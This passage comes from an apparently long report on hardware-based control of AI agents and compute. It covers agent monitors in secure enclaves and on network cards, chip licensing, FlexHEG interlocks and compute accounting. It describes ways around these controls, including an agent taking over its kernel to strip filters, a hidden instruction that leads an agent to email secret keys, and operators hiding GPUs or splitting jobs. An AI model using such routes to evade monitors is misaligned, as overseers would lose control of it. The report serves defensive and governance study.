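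The monitor checks which tool the agent calls, but it can't inspect what the tool does while it runs. A tool with a security flaw might open its own network connection. KNOX relies on filters in the Linux kernel to stop this. In a test with 100 forbidden actions, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the monitor with the filters stopped all 100.

Those filters run in a kernel inside the same protected machine as the agent, so an agent that took over the kernel could remove them and tamper with the monitor. The attestation report also doesn't prove that the filters were installed for a particular task. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the filters to the measurements that TDX can extend while a machine runs.

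KNOX's threat model excludes an agent that attacks in this way and assumes that the models are standard open ones from trusted sources. These assumptions fit poorly with the design's purpose. Duddu and colleagues criticise earlier approaches for trusting developers who may be malicious, and a regulator would often be testing a company's own model, which might not deserve the trust KNOX places in public models.

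### Many agents in one machine

AMD limits a server to about 500 confidential virtual machines, so an arrangement like Airlock's, with two machines for each agent, would allow at most about 250 agents per server. Starting one of these machines took about 18 seconds in tests by Bodea and colleagues. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, instead puts many agents into a single SEV-SNP machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them from the software that supervises them.

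A small monitor runs at the highest level. The policy engine and the code that operates the network and disk run at the next level, and the agents run below that. Agents have no direct network access. Supervising code also sets up each agent's page tables, which should prevent the agent from accessing memory that the machine shares with the host.

Omega checks agents' tool calls and the messages they send to one another. A policy can name permitted servers and files, limit how often an agent may use a function, or require the user's consent. In one published example, which resembles the customer-list case, a hidden instruction tells an agent to email a file of secret keys to a Gmail address, and a list of approved servers and recipients blocks the email.

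The language model runs on an H100 GPU inside the protected system, so the agent can work on the customer list without sending it to an outside company, as the agent did in Airlock's tests.

Omega's threat model includes a hostile cloud provider and agents that can be misled by bad instructions. It is weaker for agents that attack the system itself. Omega measures each component before use, but Bodea and colleagues assume that the component then behaves as measured, and they don't try to defend against a later compromise.

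Omega's design depends on separation by privilege level, but the prototype doesn't yet include it, so Bodea and colleagues estimated its overhead from a separate measurement. Switching between levels and back took 24,465 processor cycles, which they expect to add no more than 0.03 per cent to a task's running time. In tests without the separation, each turn of an agent's work took 7 per cent longer than in ordinary virtual machines, and 5 to 20 per cent less time than with one confidential machine per agent. They also used an automated prover to verify Omega's attestation protocol, which is used to check that a result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof doesn't cover whether an agent can get around the policy engine.

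### Moving the gate to the network card

Airlock, KNOX and Omega all run the checker on the same server processor as the agent. Some network cards, called SmartNICs or data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors and memory and can run the checker instead.

*SADRA* (2026), an access-control design for data centres in which servers share resources over a network, explains that the card's position helps because every remote request has to pass through it. Host software can submit requests but can't change the card's rules. The card therefore meets two of Anderson's three requirements, at least against an adversary without physical access. Amazon's Nitro system and NVIDIA's BlueField cards already move some security functions off the host in this way.

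In the customer-list example, the agent could take over the operating system and even the hypervisor, then open a direct connection. Its packets would still have to pass through the card, which could drop them.

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Sentry, a product of this kind that runs on BlueField-4 cards and works with OpenShell. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses to them, verifies identities, and controls access to data and tools. NVIDIA claims that attackers who control the host can't tamper with or bypass BlueField's policies. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report on the launch, calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour.

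NVIDIA also says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. Like periodic inspection from TrustZone's secure world, this could be too slow to stop the customer list from leaking, so the card would have to refuse the connection before any of the file went out.

A card that only forwards encrypted traffic can read the destination but not the contents. To check a file or replace a fake access key, it would have to handle the encryption itself, as Airlock's supervisor does. The card also can't stop an action that never reaches the network, such as deleting the customer list from the server's own disk.

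Abdollahi and colleagues propose moving Airlock's supervisor onto such a card, including the file rules, the access keys and the log. The card would have to support TDISP, a standard for securely connecting devices to confidential virtual machines. The designer would also have to protect the memory that the card and the virtual machine use to exchange data, tie the card's rules to one agent's machine, and make the card that machine's only connection. They regard Sentry as a step toward this design.

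NVIDIA argues in a post on agent software that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. The same is true if the operator can decline. Hardwareluxx notes that the operator's policies determine what Sentry allows. A company that owns its servers could change those policies, or install a second network card that doesn't enforce any.

When a company rents its servers, the cloud provider controls the building and can control the card. The provider could then prevent the customer from changing the rules or adding another connection, even if the customer has full control of the software on the server. A regulator might find it easier to oversee a few large cloud providers than all their customers. But this would restrain only companies that rent, and only if the provider was willing to enforce the rules against a paying customer.

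In May 2026, Forough and colleagues found no established system that combined the available hardware protections into a complete defence for agents in everyday use. Airlock and KNOX have appeared since, but both are research prototypes.

| Design | What it checks | Hardware | Does it assume a hostile agent? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock | Network and file requests from the agent's machine | Arm CCA, approximated on a development board | Yes, with control of its own kernel and help from the host | No trial against an attacker |
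| KNOX | Tool calls, with kernel filters for system calls | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | No; outside material may mislead the agent | No proof that the filters are installed |
| Omega | Tool calls and messages between agents | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Partly; it restrains misled agents but not components compromised after measurement | Prototype lacks separation by privilege level |
| Sentry | Agents' requests and responses that pass through the network card | NVIDIA BlueField-4 | Yes, including one that has taken over the host | Security claims come from the manufacturer |

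## Building the check into the AI chip

A company can run its agent under an attested checker on one machine and without a checker on another. The second machine may just be another virtual machine on the same server. A regulator would get an accurate report about the first machine and no report about the second.

To get around a cap on computation, an operator needs to hide only a small share of its GPUs. In Gloria Z's example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, the hidden 1 per cent (100 GPUs, or 10^17 operations per second) would reach the threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, 10^24 operations, in about 116 days. To keep the operator from reaching the threshold within a year, an auditor would have to account for all but about 32 of the 10,000 GPUs. These figures assume that the GPUs run at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, closer to what large training runs achieve, the 100 GPUs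 would need about 290 days.

NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't solve this, because the operator can leave it off. Several researchers therefore propose building the check into GPUs and other AI chips (accelerators), so that any second machine with such chips would also contain it. This would not replace the policy checker, because a chip that multiplies numbers can't detect that some of them represent a customer list. But it could stop the company from running the agent's model on a server without a checker.

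### Licences that expire

A key broker can withhold the key to a model's weights, but this doesn't restrain someone who trains a new model or already has an unencrypted copy. Licensing the chip itself can restrain them too, because the chip can't compute without a licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this "offline licensing" could work. The report came out of a workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

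1. A licence provider, such as a regulator, signs a small file that states a chip's ID, a serial number and an amount of work.
2. The operator loads the file onto the chip. The chip doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which the manufacturer has put in memory that nobody can change. It rejects files made for other chips and files it has already used.
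4. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and subtracts it from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets a new licence.

The system fails closed, because the chips soon stop working if an operator cuts off contact with the regulator. The meter has to keep its count when the power is off, or the operator could restore the allowance by restarting the chip. Flash memory can store the count but wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the count once more when the power fails.

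*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a design by James Petrie that is meant to be hard to remove. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for defences against side channels and voltage glitches, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply to make a check fail.

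Some of the necessary parts already exist. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock some features of their processors. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but they are meant for debugging, and users can reset them. Neither product was designed to restrain an owner who attacks the chip.

The amount of slowdown also matters. In a RAND version of the scheme, a chip without a licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal speed. This slowdown would ruin most businesses, but 10,000 GPUs at 1 per cent still perform 10^17 operations per second, the same as the hidden share in Gloria Z's example. To enforce a threshold of 10^24, the chips would have to stop completely.

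A licence also limits how much a chip computes but doesn't identify what it computes. The data centre in the example performs 10^24 operations every 28 hours, even if it only answers customers' questions. A regulator therefore couldn't cap a single training run by limiting each chip's total operations without leaving the data centre idle most of the time.

The regulator could instead renew licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips followed the rules, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Part II*, the technical volume of a report for the British research agency ARIA. Chips on a hidden machine would have no acceptable records, so they would stop when their current licences ran out. With monthly licences, the operator could still do forbidden work for up to a month. The auditor would also need records that the operator couldn't forge or borrow from another chip.

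### Chips that run only approved code

In one sentence of a list of research ideas, O'Gara and colleagues also mention chips that can run programs only inside a TEE. Such a chip wouldn't need to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones, because it would never run them side by side. Components that the two share, such as caches, are a common source of leaks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest the design for this reason, not as a way to make enforcement compulsory.

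A TEE-only chip would nevertheless prevent the operator from leaving the protection off. But the operator could still load a forbidden training program into the TEE, which would then hide that program from inspectors. To enforce a policy, the chip would also have to refuse any code whose measurement or signature a regulator had not approved. SGX has a check of this kind, but on Linux the kernel controls which signers it accepts.

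O'Gara and colleagues warn that the extra encryption in a TEE may slow some AI work unacceptably. They suggest that a simple cryptographic module and tamper-resistant meters might be enough for some purposes. Alternatively, they suggest, a separate processor beside the AI chip could run the trusted code without slowing the chip down.

A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that the GPU check the model instead of the program. The GPU would refuse to load a model's weights without a certificate from a safety authority, much as browsers expect a certificate from a website. The post suggests adding the check to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its GPUs. NVIDIA could release this update quickly, but CUDA runs on the operator's computer, where the operator could alter it or keep an old version. Firmware on the chip would be harder to replace. Petrie and Aarne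 explain that a chip with secure boot accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and that rollback protection makes it reject older versions.

The post reports a proof of concept built with AMD SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines on a CPU, so the proof of concept doesn't show that a GPU could make the same check. The post also acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably certify a model as safe, and proposes certifying instead that it is the developer's unaltered original. This would block harmless modifications as well as dangerous ones, so the post would apply the rule only to the most powerful models. The rule would also be hard to apply to training, because the weights change at every step.

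### A second processor in the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most ambitious of these proposals. Software in a TEE can't stop an operator from running other software on the chip, so Petrie and Aarne propose adding a much smaller computer, the guarantee processor, to monitor the accelerator and apply the rules. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering.

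In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. The interlock could block a forbidden workload because the accelerator has no other connection, just as an agent has no connection except through Airlock's supervisor. The design also doesn't rely on the accelerator's internal workings being trustworthy, which makes it easier to adapt to chips from different manufacturers.

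The interlock can also encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor gets a list of the accelerators that its own accelerator may send data to. It can either request an outside authority's approval of the list or look up the other chips' public keys in a local table. It then creates an encryption key for the session and sends it only to the chips on the list, so accelerators outside the group can't read the data. If the authority's approval is required, the operator can't secretly join 100 chips into a cluster, because their guarantee processors won't exchange keys without it.

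An interlock closer to the accelerator's core can monitor more of the work but has to handle more data. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over its direct links to other GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the link to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on the direct links would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing capacity, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11 per cent. Dedicated hardware could reduce this overhead.

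Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for the check for developers who can't redesign the GPU. Data centre companies already replace these cards with their own, and the newest can handle 100 gigabytes per second. But a network card doesn't carry the traffic on direct links between GPUs, and NVIDIA's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs that way. At the rate in Gloria Z's example, one such rack could reach 10^24 operations in about 160 days without its GPUs using the card to communicate with each other. Data entering and leaving the rack would still pass through the card, and the card could read the GPUs' memory over PCIe, but Petrie and Aarne caution that a sophisticated operator might falsify those readings.

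### The enclosure

Without an enclosure, an operator could remove the interlock or wire around it. Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of enclosure, suited to operators who differ in how much they mind getting caught.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector whether someone has opened it. It could rely on seals and cameras like those used to monitor nuclear material. This works when the operator wants to appear compliant, but an operator who no longer cares about appearing compliant can break the seals and keep using the chips.

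A tamper-responsive enclosure destroys the chip when someone breaks in. A mesh of fine conductors in its walls can detect a cut, and a battery can keep the sensors working when the power is off. The enclosure could then release a charge from capacitors into the chip, or ignite a thin layer of reactive metal on its surface. An operator's promise about future chip use needs this kind of enclosure, because the operator might later decide to break the promise openly.

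The enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip, through air holes or coolant pipes that an attacker could try to use. False alarms would be expensive because each one would destroy a working chip. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year, the data centre would lose about ten working chips a year. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to design, but a single break-in exposes more chips, and technicians can't open it to replace a failed chip.

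Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mostly for small devices that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four current devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They also say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

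### Changing the rules later

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them. If the parties were seven governments and five had to sign, the processor would check each signature, ignore duplicates and install the new rules once it had counted five valid signatures. Minor changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range, could require fewer signatures.

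An operator might not install a stricter rule. Petrie and Aarne solve this with expiring licences that name the oldest version of the rules a chip may use. A chip with older rules stops when its current licence runs out, so an operator with a three-month licence could delay a new rule by up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten the delay but give operators more work.

The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption in fine detail. It monitors the chip from outside and is not an interlock. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop the enclosure, the processor and the software that checks the rules. They estimated that deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts are easy to fit to existing machines. Their target of having the system ready for large-scale use by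 2027 was at the optimistic end of that estimate.

### Counting the work behind one model

The rule that Petrie and Aarne work out in most detail is a limit on the operations that contribute to one model. Adding up every chip's total would count unrelated jobs, as the 28-hour calculation shows. Their method instead follows the data from chip to chip:

1. Each accelerator restarts with its memory cleared. Its interlock takes a new ID and sets its count to zero.
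2. The interlock counts the operations that its own accelerator performs.
3. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches its log, which lists every contributing ID with that ID's latest count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new IDs to its own log. If an ID is already there, it keeps the higher count.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the correct total of 3,000. A log with a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange.

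An operator could try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, exporting the half-trained model and bringing it back as "training data" for a new run. The interlock therefore records a hash of all incoming data and admits large amounts only if an auditor has vouched for the data or a waiting period has passed. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month wait, an operator would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting.

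The count leaves out work whose results an accelerator never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. It also depends on each chip counting accurately. Most importantly, it covers only chips that have an interlock. If the operator trains and uses a model entirely on older chips, no log will record the work.

### Recognising forbidden work

Other rules depend on what kind of work the chip is doing, such as training a model or running a finished one. Clues include the chip's power use, memory traffic and communication patterns. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model under cooperative conditions, but says nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

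An operator who has a copy of the classifier can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. Petrie and Aarne reply that these changes may make the job less efficient, and that regulators could keep old records and recheck them with better classifiers. Rechecking might deter an operator who fears discovery, but not one who needs to escape notice only until the model is finished.

An operator could also split the job into smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. The analysis found that a developer could in theory have presented the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Developers have also learned to train models across distant sites with little communication. The computers that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so there was little traffic to reveal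 that they were working together.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to make the developer declare each operation as the chip performs it. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. This would need only a small fraction of the accelerator's computing power. They suggest a processor that can match one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Software could use the verified declarations to work out whether the chips were training a model or had run a required safety test. The obstacle is the volume of declarations from a large number of chips. If each chip produced 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte per second, too much for each guarantee processor to keep a full copy. Petrie and Aarne say this approach needs significant research before anyone can deploy it.

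### How close the proposals are to use

In April 2026 Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to implementation. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

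| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Needs many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Cloud providers' billing and hardware records | Currently deployable | Does not cover companies' own data centres |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
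| Registry of chips | Near-term | Needs a secure way to identify each chip |
| Remote attestation and licensing | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against states | Existing hardware is not built to resist its owner |
| TEE attestation of AI workloads | Requires R&D | Hard to extend to large groups of GPUs |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Early versions may have weaker security |
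| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Takes years to design and to replace older chips |
| Training that starts only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed procedure if one party fails to respond |

The rating for TEE attestation is based partly on an earlier limit of one GPU. NVIDIA now supports attestation on eight-GPU servers, but a large training run uses thousands of GPUs.

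Cloud companies can already refuse service to a customer, but most other mechanisms that are ready observe computation without stopping it. The law has not filled this gap. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 United States executive order required developers to report large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that both relied on companies' self-reported figures.

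Ansari also sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can address. Well-funded groups outside government could also use side channels and voltage glitches. States could cut into chips and rewire them with specialised laboratory equipment, or plant a flaw during design or manufacture. Ansari argues that states couldn't afford to rewire thousands of chips one by one, so the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than complying for the first two tiers and leave evidence when a state cheats.

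This argument is stronger for licences than for attestation. A chip needs only the provider's public key to check a licence, so an attacker who extracts that key gains nothing and has to alter every chip separately. To sign an attestation report, however, the chip needs a secret key. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers who opened one server could then sign false reports for any number of others, so a state may need only one expensive attack on a single chip.

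### Chips already sold

None of the hardware proposals affects chips that operators already own, unless someone retrofits them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of such chips is growing quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

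They reply that retrofitted parts or new firmware could arrive sooner. An operator who wants to cheat would be unlikely to volunteer for either, so inspectors would have to find the chips and fit the parts, and firmware would need the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne's estimate also concerns the most advanced models. A hundred GPUs of the kind in Gloria Z's example can reach the treaty's threshold in four months, and will still be able to after frontier companies have moved to newer GPUs.

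Smugglers have moved far more chips than that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, before the United States Department of Justice dismantled it. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 GPUs. Gomes nevertheless favours hardware controls over restrictions on publishing models, and suggests limiting how much computation a chip performs for workloads without attestation.

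### Trusting the company that makes the keys

Attestation depends on the manufacturer as well as the chip. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA certify the keys that their chips use to sign reports. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a key can produce a valid report for any software, without having a chip. A government could order a manufacturer in its own country to do this, so a rival state would have little reason to trust the reports.

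O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own secret key, so that the factory has no copy to steal. The manufacturer still certifies the matching public key, however, and could certify a false one. Gloria Z suggests involving several parties' keys, or deriving a chip's identity from tiny physical variations that nobody can choose or copy.

The design of the chip raises the same difficulty, because a manufacturer could hide a way around the rules in it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree. Open designs for security chips already exist, and Gloria Z notes that some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Factories and supply chains are much harder to examine,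 and if an auditor inspects a factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor.

Auditing a small open processor is more realistic than auditing an entire GPU. This is an advantage of FlexHEG, but it depends on the guarantee processor getting accurate information about a GPU whose own design is secret. Gloria Z considers the inability to audit hardware the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance.

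### Who controls the switch

Whoever issues licences can shut down other people's computers. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, because a few states, above all the United States, would hold that power. By contrast, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many proposals, can't switch off a country's reactors. Ansari also reports that some of FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic checking on the chip is probably not feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

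O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the United States National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while giving government agencies a way to listen in. Objections to the surveillance and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A licensing system would also attract attackers, since anyone who took control of it could disrupt every service that depended on the chips.

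The proposed safeguards include open designs, legal limits and controls that apply only to advanced data centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. Enforcing rules on the chip itself could also reduce the data that companies have to share with governments.

Sharing control among governments helps with some abuses, but it can let a minority of them stop the chips. If a licence needs five signatures out of seven, no single government can stop the chips, but any three can by refusing to sign. If it needs all seven, any one can. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent minimum, under which chips keep running at reduced speed whatever the governments decide. This would protect operators from a complete shutdown, but a cheat could use the reduced speed too. If the minimum were 10 per cent, 1,000 chips at that speed would do the work of the 100 in the hidden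 cluster. And no one could fix a security flaw in the permanent rules without the users' cooperation.

### Accounting without new chips

Until such hardware exists, an auditor could combine several partial checks. Gloria Z suggests comparing an operator's declared work with the data centre's power use and network traffic, since training and inference have different patterns in both. Small discrepancies would be harder to detect. If each GPU drew 1,200 watts, the hundred hidden GPUs would use 120 kilowatts out of 12 megawatts, which ordinary changes in demand could conceal. According to Ansari, no published study gives an error rate for detecting training from power use alone.

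An auditor could also challenge individual GPUs. If an operator claims that a GPU is running a certain model, the auditor can demand a quick calculation that uses that model's weights. A GPU that doesn't have the weights in its own memory can't return the result in time. Random challenges make it harder for an operator to use a GPU for something else while claiming that it is running approved work.

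Recomputation checks the declarations themselves. The operator commits to a record of each job, with hashes in place of the private data. The auditor then picks some jobs at random and has them run again, inside a TEE if the model and data must stay secret. If 1 per cent of the declared jobs were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But the operator could instead exaggerate the computation in every job by 1 per cent. The outputs would all be correct, so the auditor would have to measure the computation in each job very precisely to notice.

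Recomputation also can't reveal a job that nobody declared. In one arrangement Gloria Z describes, all the data centre's encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The operator must then show that each one belongs to a declared job and reproduce the result. But a training run that stays inside the building sends few packets through the gateway, and a run in another building sends none. According to Gloria Z, there is no settled design for accounting for every job, even in a data centre the auditor knows about.
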